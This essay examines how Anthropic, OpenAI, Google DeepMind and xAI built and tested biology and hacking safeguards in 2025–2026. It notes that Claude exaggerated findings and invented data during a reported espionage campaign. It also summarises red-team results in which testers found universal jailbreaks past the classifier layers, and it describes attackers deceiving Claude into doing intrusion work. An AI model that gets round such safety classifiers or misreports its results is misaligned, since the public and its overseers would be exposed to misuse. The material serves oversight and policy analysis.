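ASL-3 applied to all four kinds of CBRN weapon, and the announcement described the classifiers as blocking harmful CBRN information. But in a footnote to its longer report, Anthropic said the classifiers were at first "focused exclusively on biological weapons", and that it was considering whether to extend them to some other CBRN threats. The public challenge had used questions about chemical weapons, so Anthropic evidently knew how to build a filter for those too. For chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, Opus 4 still relied on the older protections, including its training to refuse.

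Even within biology, Anthropic did not design the safeguards to stop users from finding single facts that are easy to look up. It also admitted that they protected less well against attackers who needed only a little help or who took an approach it had not studied. It thought both kinds of attacker were less likely than the threat it had planned for.

The standard did not cover any other misuse, including fraud and hacking. The new classifiers would not have flagged a criminal using Opus 4 to break into company networks, because Anthropic had no hacking threshold and had trained the classifiers on biology. The activation is therefore evidence of how seriously Anthropic took one catastrophic kind of misuse in May 2025, but very little evidence of its concern about the kinds that were already common.

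The narrow scope also meant that the filter rarely inconvenienced customers, since few of them ask about the steps of making a biological weapon. Anthropic argued that it also made attempts to get around the filter less likely, since most people with legitimate work had no reason to try.

### Security and the dispute over insiders

Classifiers offer no protection if someone steals the model weights and runs the model elsewhere, so ASL-3 also included a security standard. Anthropic added more than 100 security controls, most of which were established practice at other security-conscious companies. For example, an employee who needed access to the weights had to give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expired automatically. Company computers ran only software on an approved list.

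Anthropic considered its limits on outbound data more unusual. A large model's weights fill a very big file, so limiting how fast data can leave slows a thief down and makes them more likely to be caught. To take invented figures, copying a one-terabyte file at one megabyte per second would take over 11 days. Anthropic called the limits preliminary and expected to tighten them until it would be very hard to steal the weights before someone noticed.

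In its security standard, Anthropic expected 5–10% of its employees to work on security. At launch, 5.2% did, counting "security-adjacent" roles, which is close to the bottom of that range. This is one of the few public figures for the effort behind ASL-3.

On May 14, eight days before the launch, Anthropic changed the standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Before then, it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic still promised robust controls against employees who could not get access to the systems that process model weights.

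One outside critic argued that the change could be large, because nobody outside Anthropic knew how many employees could get this access. Criminal hackers commonly break into a company by taking over an employee's account, so the critic doubted that Anthropic could be well protected against organised crime while leaving these employees out. The timing also raised the possibility that Anthropic had changed its original standard because it had failed to meet it. The critic had no proof of this and acknowledged that temporary measures might have kept the company in compliance.

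Anthropic called the amendment a "minor revision" and argued that theft of the weights accounted for little of the risk at either CBRN-3 or AI R&D-4. The critic answered that thieves might want the model for other reasons, and that it could spread widely once stolen. The critic added that a less careful developer could use a stolen model to speed up its own research.

Another critic later doubted that Anthropic could stop executives at the cloud companies that host Claude from extracting its weights. Anthropic replied that it applied ASL-3 to its cloud environments without exception, and that the May 14 amendment addressed the concern. The critic took this to mean that Anthropic counted such executives as sophisticated insiders, which would extend the exclusion well beyond Anthropic's own staff.

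Anthropic probably had the better argument on biology, where even the first critic thought the lower bar was defensible. The objection about automated research is harder to answer, and Google DeepMind had recommended stronger security at its own research thresholds for much the same reason. Anthropic relaxed the one automatic protection at AI R&D-4 and left the biology filters alone, which would be odd if concern about automated research had been drawing its attention away from misuse. It seems likelier that the company relaxed the protection because strict controls on people who work with the weights every day would slow research.

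### The classifiers became cheaper and more accurate

Anthropic kept working on the filters after launch. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported weaknesses in the previous generation, which judged an answer without seeing the request that produced it. Their replacement evaluated the two together. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in about 695,000 attempts on the older system and two in about 226,000 on the new one, about half the rate. With only two found on the new system, the true improvement could be much larger or smaller.

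Reading requests and answers together increased the filter's compute use by about 50%. Cunningham and colleagues reduced it by screening all traffic with a simple check and sending only suspicious conversations to a better one. The lightest check, a linear probe, reuses calculations that the main model has already made while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation. The final design used over 40 times less compute than their first replacement, or about 27 times less than the older system.

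The new design flagged 0.05% of real conversations in a trial. In over 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to every question. However, expert testers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, though this took much effort and automated tools. Bounty results therefore probably understate what the best attackers can do.

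Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the biology classifiers had been off for 11 months of exchanges with contractors. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 *Risk Report*. The contractors were presumably less dangerous than anonymous customers, but a company that regarded biological misuse as its most urgent danger should have noticed a gap of this size much sooner, or not have allowed it.

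### Separate thresholds for known and novel weapons

In 2026, Anthropic replaced the CBRN thresholds with two, CB-1 and CB-2, that covered only chemical and biological weapons. In its September summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described CB-1 as the ability to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. This is close to the old CBRN-3. A model reaches CB-2 if it can do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

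Anthropic had reworded CB-2 in May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of company policy changes, the earlier wording was about helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new wording required a model to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification. The new wording appears harder to meet, so Anthropic could keep placing stronger models below the threshold. Anthropic changed the policy again in July, and Anthropic (2026) listed that version as current in December.

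Models were by then much closer to the line for novel weapons than Opus 4 had been. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, it placed the model below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 at CB-1 only, again with some uncertainty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, because it shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

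Anthropic also kept Mythos 5.2, its strongest public model in November, below CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but complained that Anthropic had not said what result would have changed it. In one exercise, graders estimated that the participants' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz doubted that this method would predict a sudden jump in ability. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* found that the earlier judgement on Mythos 5.1 rested mostly on labour-intensive tests with human participants, in which the model had shown poor strategic judgement and weak ideas.

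### Anthropic accepted much higher costs in 2026

The protections on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went much further than those on Opus 4. Anthropic sold the same underlying model in two forms, Fable for everyone and Mythos for vetted organisations. At launch on June 9, 2026, Fable 5 passed requests on certain topics to a weaker model, which happened in under 5% of sessions on average (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic later explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had deliberately blocked nearly all biology questions because it could not yet reliably separate dangerous ones from ordinary research.

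An update in August cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. People could again ask Fable 5 about lab results or symptoms, but it was still unusable for professional biology research and drug development because Anthropic continued to divert questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design. By November, Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.2 to biomedical organisations through a verification programme (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

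Independent testing suggests that refusals were still a large burden on ordinary users that autumn. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks model responses to 542 expert-written biology prompts. In early November, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%, but it still refused more than two in five. Some of these prompts were close to the boundary between harmless and harmful requests, so an average user would have met fewer refusals.

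CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported in September 2026 that the company had also blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development. Anthropic designed ASL-3 to guard against novices. Trained scientists pose a different threat, and a short, expert exchange is harder to recognise as misuse than months of basic questions.

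### Effort and rank

Anthropic spent months working on classifiers for the Opus 4 safeguards before it had to use them, and it paid for outside testing. It also accepted some extra computing on every conversation and kept the protections on even though it never established that the model required them.

The drawbacks of the 2025 safeguards were still small enough for a company to accept without caring about misuse above all else. The research version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, which affects about one request in 260. Fable 5's launch is a harder test because Anthropic gave up nearly a whole field of use where it believes AI can do the most good. This suggests that its concern about misuse was genuine, at least by 2026. But Anthropic also said the alternative was to delay the model's general release by weeks or months, so the broad filter let it start selling the model sooner.

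Much of the effort could have served more than one concern. Commercial interest alone would have given Anthropic reason to protect its model weights from theft, and its policy required the same security for models that could automate junior researchers' work. Sharma and colleagues noted that staff could rewrite the classifiers' constitution to cover risks from misaligned models as well.

When Anthropic released Opus 4, it did not publish a comparison between its biology safeguards and what the same engineers and computing power could have done about automated research. The safeguards therefore cannot show whether Anthropic gave priority to biological misuse or to automated research.

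## OpenAI's High biology rating and similar steps at Google DeepMind and xAI

In the 90 days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI each announced safeguards for a model that might help people make biological weapons. OpenAI published the fullest account, starting with a warning on June 18, 2025. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) predicted that the company's upcoming models would reach High in biology, the level at which they could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. OpenAI did not think it "acceptable to wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding on safeguards.

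OpenAI admitted that its tests relied on assumptions that were hard to check and could not definitively predict misuse. It had already put early versions of the protections on o3, a reasoning model from April that it rated below High, and used what it learned to fix problems in its human review process. Predicting the rating in public also made it harder for OpenAI to find reasons to rate the next model lower.

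### The evidence behind the rating

The next model was ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released on July 17. It could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. OpenAI acknowledged in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it did "not have definitive evidence that this model could meaningfully help a novice" cause severe biological harm, but chose a "precautionary approach" and treated the model as High. Earlier models had come close to the threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that several seemingly minor improvements could together take a model across it.

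ChatGPT agent's test results were mixed. On 350 virology troubleshooting questions, it did no better than earlier models, although even the much older GPT-4o beat the average human score of 40%. On questions about fixing faulty laboratory protocols, it scored higher than any other OpenAI model tested but below the 42% median of 19 scientists with PhDs.

SecureBio judged the agent about as good as o3 at most tasks, but better at those that involved finding and combining many sources. On ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature, the agent got four right and o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favours the agent, and ten is a very small sample.

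OpenAI also asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with a version of the model that did not refuse dangerous requests. They thought the model could substantially help graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. Inexperienced people would still need practical skills, and the model made mistakes that could set even semi-experienced users back by months. The experts worried most about a resourceful novice who kept trying. OpenAI's evidence was weakest for novices, the group it used to define High.

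OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7 and treated its reasoning version as High too. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described the model as still "on the cusp" of the threshold and explained that OpenAI had applied the rating "primarily to ensure organizational readiness for future updates". SecureBio had found that GPT-5 performed about as well as o3. OpenAI published SecureBio's results, which also covered xAI's Grok 4, with the model.

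| SecureBio test | o3 (below High) | GPT-5 (treated as High) | Grok 4 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, text questions only | 44.8% | 46.0% | 45.8% | Not given |
| Human pathogens | 58.3% | 53.7% | 51.4% | 30.8% |
| Molecular biology | 49.2% | 48.0% | 51.7% | 32.4% |
| Questions few scientists can answer | 44.1% | 47.6% | 37.4% | Not given |

Between April and August, OpenAI changed how it treated roughly the same level of biological ability. In a July 2025 post, *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, Stein-Perlman argued that OpenAI had never explained why it thought o3 gave novices no meaningful help, even though o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. Either OpenAI should have rated o3 High in April, or it was more cautious about GPT-5 than the evidence required. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, took a more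 favourable view in *Risky Business*, recommending OpenAI's willingness to rate ChatGPT agent High without definitive evidence as a model for other developers.

### How OpenAI's safeguards worked

Like Anthropic, OpenAI assumed that an attacker would have to question a model for weeks or months, so it focused on preventing universal jailbreaks. It also prepared for skilled biologists who might use the model to make or modify known threats, a risk its definition of High did not cover. This preparation is some of the better evidence that OpenAI was trying to reduce the danger and not only to comply with its own rules.

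OpenAI trained its models to refuse any request for help with weapons. Many other biology questions are dual-use, meaning that the same answer could serve medicine or a weapon. For these, the models were trained to explain the science without giving detailed, usable instructions. Earlier models had learned either to answer a request fully or to refuse it, depending on whether the request seemed acceptable. For GPT-5, OpenAI used a new method called safe-completions, which trained the model to give the most helpful answer it could while keeping the answer itself within safety limits. This suits biology, where a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same question.

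A two-stage monitor then checked users' messages, material from outside tools and the model's final answers. A fast classifier flagged anything related to biology and passed it to a slower reasoning model, which rated how dangerous the content was and determined whether the user could see it. OpenAI ran this system on all ChatGPT agent traffic.

OpenAI also scanned conversations for signs of a weapons project. Staff and biothreat experts reviewed suspicious accounts, banned offenders and could report extreme cases to the police. Identifying and banning individuals was harder with GPT-5, because OpenAI also sold access to software developers whose customers it did not know. It introduced an identifier that developers could attach to each user, so that OpenAI could block one person without cutting off the developer. If a developer's service kept sending harmful biology requests and the developer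 would not use the identifier, OpenAI could withdraw the developer's access.

To protect the model weights, OpenAI relied on access controls, limits on outbound data and monitoring. It described these measures only in general terms and did not say which kinds of thief they could stop.

### What the tests found

OpenAI published separate results for the model's training and for the monitor. It used the same monitor for both products.

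| Protection | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training, ChatGPT agent | Difficult prompts from testers with biosafety-related PhDs | 87.9% safe answers |
| Training, GPT-5 | The same prompts | 92.1% safe answers; o3 gave 82.9% |
| Fast classifier | Sample resembling ordinary traffic | Caught 96.0% of biology content |
| Reasoning monitor | Difficult examples, including past successful jailbreaks | Caught 83.8% of dangerous content; 64.7% of its flags were correct |

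If GPT-5's training and the reasoning monitor failed independently, about 1.3% of difficult prompts would get past both (7.9% × 16.2%). The real figure could be much higher for a determined attacker, who would look for prompts that defeat both. About a third of the monitor's flags in this test were false alarms, which OpenAI accepted in order to catch more dangerous content.

Human testers found more serious problems. Before the launch of ChatGPT agent, 16 people with biosafety-related PhDs submitted 179 reports, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk limits. OpenAI fixed these or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. The UK AI Security Institute, which could read the monitor's reasoning and OpenAI's unpublished policy, found seven universal attacks on early versions, all of which OpenAI patched.

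For GPT-5, 19 testers with biology PhDs spent about 380 hours looking for weaknesses and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. OpenAI considered the information in only three practically useful for weapons, and it believed the monitor would have blocked those. In a larger contest run by the security company Gray Swan, about 1% of 28,367 attempts succeeded against the model. OpenAI checked 60 of the successes and concluded that the monitor would have stopped 58 and that the other two were grading errors. However, the British institute again found a jailbreak that got past every layer, and OpenAI was still working on a fix when it published the results.

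To test enforcement, OpenAI sent two days of its testers' traffic through the review process. The process flagged every active tester, and staff banned them all. The testers asked many dangerous questions in a short time, so they were probably easier to spot than a patient attacker. Stein-Perlman doubted that bans would work, because people could use several accounts.

OpenAI also tested ChatGPT agent, with its safeguards on, with people who had science backgrounds outside biology. They took two one-hour quizzes about producing known biological agents, one with ChatGPT agent and one with only search engines and similar resources. For one biological agent, average scores were 44.7% without the model and 50.5% with it. For the other, they were 37.8% and 36.9%. The study was designed to detect only a large benefit, so it could easily have missed a modest one. Because the safeguards were on,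 the results are also little evidence of how much the underlying model could have helped.

### Google DeepMind and xAI published much less

Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on August 1. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that the model had reached the alert threshold for CBRN weapons, an early warning that a model is approaching the level at which the company's framework calls for protections. Google DeepMind could not rule out that the model had already reached that level. Fifteen experts from inside and outside the company thought the model gave substantially more help than web searches with some stages of an attack. Outside testers found that it still made errors that only an expert would notice.

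Google DeepMind responded with blocks on dangerous answers, slower monitoring of past use, and account bans. It also wrote an internal safety case before the launch, but published neither the case nor any figure for how well the biology safeguards worked. The document that described these measures did give detailed scores for the model's hacking ability, including that it solved three of 13 hard challenges.

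Fortune (2025) reported on July 17 that xAI had released Grok 4 without a safety report. In its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated August 20, xAI called the model's expert-level biology its "area of highest concern". The company had added filters for the critical steps in making biological and chemical weapons, and it rated the overall risk of misuse as low. According to xAI, Grok 4 answered at most 1% of harmful requests, even when testers used jailbreaks. But those requests covered crime in general, so the figure doesn't measure how well the biology filters work, and xAI published no test of those filters.

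Stein-Perlman compared the four companies that month. The table summarises his judgements.

| Company | Evidence on misuse safeguards | Protection of model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reasonable plan and decent evidence, the best of the four | Adequate if its claims were true, but it excluded too many insiders |
| OpenAI | Reasonable plan and decent evidence | No substantive detail; probably slightly above security level 2 |
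| Google DeepMind | Almost no information | Credible claim to level 2, which was too low |
| xAI | Unexplained filters and dubious claims | Very implausible claim to stop non-state thieves |

Stein-Perlman thought that not even Anthropic or OpenAI had published a complete argument that its safeguards were sufficient. He noted that Grok 4 did not refuse direct requests about making a chemical weapon, though he allowed that xAI might have meant its filters to be narrow. He also wanted security level 3 at all four companies, because criminals who stole a model might publish it. He considered misuse through a company's own service a fairly small danger, so he had little reason to exaggerate the filters' shortcomings.

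### Why four companies acted within 90 days

The timing could reflect a shared priority, a shared jump in what models could do, or imitation of Anthropic. The most direct evidence for a shared priority comes from xAI, which wrote that it put biological weapons ahead of other risks because they had "the potential for the greatest scale of harm". OpenAI also applied the High rating to GPT-5 when the model's results did not clearly require it. But announcing a priority takes much less effort than testing a filter for hundreds of hours. If all four companies had cared about biological misuse to a similar degree, they should have put similar effort into showing that their safeguards worked, and Stein-Perlman found large differences.

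In the same document, xAI said it was "far more difficult" to find cybersecurity topics that would help only attackers. This statement and the company's framework both suggest that xAI gave biology its own filters partly because they were easier to build.

The models' similar capabilities explain fairly well why the question came up at all these companies in 2025. SecureBio's scores for o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were close together, and well above those of human experts where it had a comparison. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both reported clear improvements over their own earlier models. A sudden jump is harder to find at OpenAI, where o3 had performed about as well as GPT-5 months earlier. Capability therefore explains why a decision was needed at some point, but not why OpenAI made it when it did.

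The decisions may also have come close together because the companies shared tests and advisers, which made them likely to become worried at about the same time. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all used versions of SecureBio's virology test, and OpenAI and Anthropic both consulted SecureBio about the threat. This supports the view that biology got safeguards partly because its risks were easy to define and test for.

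Imitation of Anthropic is a poor explanation for OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI published its warning only 27 days after Anthropic released Opus 4, but by then it had early protections running on several models, and it later said the work had taken more than a year. Its April framework had already required safeguards at High. Anthropic's example could still have made OpenAI more willing to announce that a model might be dangerous. Imitation or pressure from critics explains xAI's steps much better, because xAI published its biology findings about a month after the criticism in Fortune and offered the least evidence.

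If Anthropic and OpenAI decided independently and the other two companies followed them, the invented probabilities used earlier would raise the odds that misuse was central by a factor of about 1.65 (0.9/0.7, squared). Someone who started at 50% would move to about 62%, compared with 73% for four independent decisions. OpenAI also did not have to rank misuse against automated research under its framework, because it found that neither ChatGPT agent nor GPT-5 had reached High in self-improvement.

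### How the rating lasted into 2026

OpenAI kept the precaution after the launches. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on July 9, treated all three models in the new family as High in biology, including the cheapest. In August, OpenAI gave the same rating and safeguards to the updated versions that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT. The rating had begun as an exception for one product and now applied to models that people used for everyday questions. xAI kept its filters for at least a few months, since its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (November 2025) still listed them for biological and chemical weapons.

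A routine rating does not guarantee strict safeguards, however. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that Sol, the strongest model in the family, answered 99% of harmless biology prompts but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, whereas the best models refused over 90%. On the same set of tests, an Anthropic model answered only 57% of harmless prompts that November, even after an improvement. Sol therefore refused far fewer legitimate requests, but it also let through more requests that SecureBio thought a model of this strength should refuse.

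OpenAI's biology work also grew beyond blocking dangerous answers. In April 2026, it introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research, and in May it began offering the model to people working on defences against biological threats. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a programme that sponsors access for approved developers. One early participant, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, screens synthetic DNA orders to catch dangerous ones. OpenAI also gave access to government partners and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which works on faster vaccine development.

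In June, OpenAI set out a wider plan in *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026). The company promised to support vaccines, treatments, diagnostics, early warning systems, better measurement of the risks and access for trusted defenders. Unlike OpenAI's own filters, these projects could reduce harm from models it does not control. They also suited its business because they supplied a new product to laboratories and governments. The plan contains no budget or numerical targets, so outsiders cannot use it to compare OpenAI's spending on biodefense with its spending on the risks of automated research.

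## Company reports of cyber misuse and the limits that followed

The biology safeguards of 2025 were meant to prevent a disaster that had not happened, but hackers were already using commercial AI models that year. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published accounts of the hackers they had caught. These accounts can establish that a kind of misuse occurred, but not how common it was.

### A criminal who extorted organisations with Claude

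Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, describes a criminal who stole organisations' data and demanded money to keep it private. The criminal used Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes software and can carry out tasks on a computer. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to over $500,000. Anthropic did not report how many victims paid or how it had found the operation.

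Anthropic was most concerned about how much of the work Claude had done. Claude had taken part in the break-ins as well as giving advice, and it had helped decide which data to steal and how much to demand. Anthropic concluded that one person could now have the impact of a criminal team. Anthropic could not know how many organisations the same person would have reached without Claude, so the count of 17 victims does not measure the model's contribution.

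Anthropic banned the accounts, started building a classifier for this kind of activity, and shared technical details with partners. The same report describes North Korean workers who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies, though they apparently couldn't do basic technical work themselves. Anthropic found many of their accounts through public reporting and private tips, so its own monitoring probably missed some.

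### An espionage campaign against about 30 targets

The best-known case came three months later, when Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company attributed the operation, which it had detected in mid-September, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman responded that the country does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

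The attackers deceived Claude about the purpose of the work, and Anthropic's systems detected the activity only after some time. Over the next ten days, the company investigated, banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers for hacking and began developing a system to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, meaning the steps of the intrusions themselves. People chose the targets and approved the major steps, which took perhaps four to six decisions per campaign. The company based its estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but did not explain how it converted these into a share of the work. That share depends heavily on how the work is measured. In one example, Claude worked for up to four hours and a person for up to ten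 minutes, so the human share measured by time would be only about 4% (10 minutes out of 250).

The estimate also seems to leave out the preparation. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people had built the software that directed Claude, and that this had been the hardest part. He thought that the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without Claude. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented data, so the attackers had to check its results.

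### OpenAI and Google described less dramatic misuse

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) counts over 40 networks of scammers, propagandists, hackers and other abusers that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. Its three hacking cases involved Russian-speaking criminals, Korean-language accounts that may have been North Korean, and Chinese-language accounts linked to attacks on Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American think tanks. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given the hackers new offensive abilities. The hackers had mostly used ChatGPT to speed up familiar work such as writing deceptive emails and fixing code. OpenAI banned the accounts and shared its findings with industry partners.

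OpenAI and Anthropic could both have been right about their own users. OpenAI's models helped Russian-speaking criminals write code that they ran elsewhere, whereas Claude Code acted directly on victims' networks. Each account also suited the company that wrote it, since OpenAI's made its product look safe and Anthropic's made its product look powerful.

Google could see more than either company because its security researchers track attackers across the internet as well as on its own model, Gemini. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) listed five malicious programs with new AI features. Attackers had used three of them in real operations, and the other two were experimental. One of the experimental programs prompted Gemini to rewrite its code so that security software would not recognise it. Google judged that the program could not yet break into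 a network, and disabled the accounts and other assets behind it.

A more worrying program came from APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, which used it against Ukraine. The program got its instructions from Qwen, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, through a service that was not run by Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, so those companies could not have stopped it by blocking hackers on their own services.

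### What researchers doubted about the November report

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are traces of an attack, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, that other organisations can look for in their own systems. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that without them, an organisation could not tell whether it had been a victim. Beaumont also said that the attackers had used standard techniques that defenders could already detect. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reported that another researcher, Daniel Card, called the whole thing a "marketing stunt".

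Klein replied that Anthropic had given the indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but had not wanted to make them public. This partly answers the complaint about usefulness, but it doesn't help organisations without such an agreement or outside researchers who want to check the story.

Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know which tasks AI had accelerated and how often people had stepped in. Murray suspected that Claude's unreliability might explain why so few of the intrusions succeeded. That is plausible, but nobody published a success rate for a human team attacking the same targets, so a handful of successes out of 30 could be better or worse than a human team would have managed.

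An error in Anthropic's public summary also added to these doubts. The summary first described thousands of requests per second. The next day, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second. The corrected rate is still much too fast for a person to type, but ordinary automated hacking tools can also reach it.

Critics also questioned the attribution to China. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use a closely monitored American model when it could have used a private one. She suggested that the hackers might have wanted to be noticed, to send Washington a message. In support of the attribution, Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of known Chinese groups, and targets that fitted the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The attackers also kept office hours,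 took weekends off and appeared to stop work for a Chinese holiday. He said there was further evidence that he could not disclose.

These objections weaken the claim that the campaign was new much more than the claim that it happened. Klein himself conceded that humans played a large role, and no critic produced evidence that Anthropic had invented the operation. Some researchers also doubted that AI agents could carry out many-step tasks unaided. That doubt was reasonable in November 2025, but OpenAI's test results made it outdated within months.

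### What can case reports show about priorities?

Companies choose which cases to publish, so the number of cases is a poor guide to the amount of misuse. OpenAI reported 40 networks in 20 months, or two a month, which reflects how many investigations its staff finished and wrote up. The count leaves out hackers who avoided detection. A rise in reported cases could mean more misuse, more investigators or better detection.

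Each company also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI could not verify what people did with ChatGPT's answers outside its service. It could link a propaganda operation it had disrupted in 2024 to another that Anthropic exposed in 2025 only because Anthropic had published details. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observed that such activity is seldom limited to one platform. Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only how Claude was used, but thought its November case probably reflected how attackers were using all the leading models. Its evidence was thin, since OpenAI had described something quite different a month earlier.

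Publicity is harder to assess because it gives a company reasons both to publish and to keep quiet. A company loses some trust when it admits that spies used its product for weeks, but a story about a model that does the work of ten hackers also advertises the model. Anthropic argued in its November report that the abilities that made Claude useful to attackers also made it crucial for defence, and advised security teams to start using AI.

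Even with these weaknesses, the reports are better evidence of current concern than the biology safeguards, which fulfilled a promise from 2023. Anthropic's framework had no threshold for hacking, so no threshold required the company to investigate or disclose these cases. It decided in 2025 to spend ten days tracing an espionage campaign and to describe publicly how its own protections had failed.

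Publishing a report is easy, however, and does not commit a company to anything. Anthropic paid close attention to hacking throughout 2025 without adding a threshold for it. The result could look much like this if automated AI research displaced misuse from the binding rules but not from people's attention. The limits that companies put on their own products in 2026 are a harder test, because they affected paying customers.

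### Access limits in 2026

| Date | Model | Reason for the limit | Who could use its hacking abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI's framework required it | Logged-in users; identity checks for frequent high-risk use |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's own decision | About 50 organisations at first, and about 150 more from June |
| June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Powerful biology and hacking abilities | Trusted partners, through Mythos 5 |
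| September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's framework required it | A small group of testers at first, then approved defenders |

OpenAI's models were getting closer to the company's High threshold for hacking. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* placed that model below the threshold, but OpenAI expected abilities to keep growing rapidly. On February 5, 2026, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* announced the first model that OpenAI treated as High in hacking. As with biology the previous summer, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but could not rule it out.

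GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the required score on all three of OpenAI's sets of tests. It improved most clearly on simulated networks, where it had to complete an attack from beginning to end. It succeeded in 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for the previous model. These networks were easier to attack than well-defended real ones because they had no staff watching for intruders. The model solved none of the realistic multi-stage attacks in another set, run by the security company Irregular. A company that wanted to give the model a lower rating could have cited these mixed results.

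OpenAI used different safeguards for a High rating in hacking than for a High rating in biology. It could not filter hacking requests as cleanly, so it relied more on who was asking. It trained the model to refuse clearly harmful actions, monitored conversations, and recorded each account's suspicious behaviour. People who often used the riskiest functions had to verify their identity to keep full access. OpenAI's framework also called for safeguards against misalignment in some uses of such a model, and critics disputed whether the company had provided them.

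These safeguards mainly addressed large, sustained campaigns that could cause severe harm. OpenAI distinguished such campaigns from conventional abuse, such as phishing, simple malware and opportunistic ransomware. Much of the misuse in its 2025 threat reports was conventional abuse. OpenAI still banned people for it, but based the High rating on what the model could do in tests, not directly on the reported misuse.

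### Anthropic withheld a model that its policy allowed it to sell

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company would not sell its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public. The model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic gave access to a group of large technology and finance companies and to over 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers obtained a similar model. It committed up to $100 million in free usage and $4 million in donations.

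Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* attributed the decision to the large increase in the model's capabilities and said that it did "not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". A commenter quoted that line in the discussion of *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think*. Some readers took it as proof that the policy had failed, because the policy had not stopped the release of a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell widely. The commenter thought this too pessimistic. Both views are compatible with the company caring about misuse, and the first also suggests that its written rules had fallen behind its concerns.

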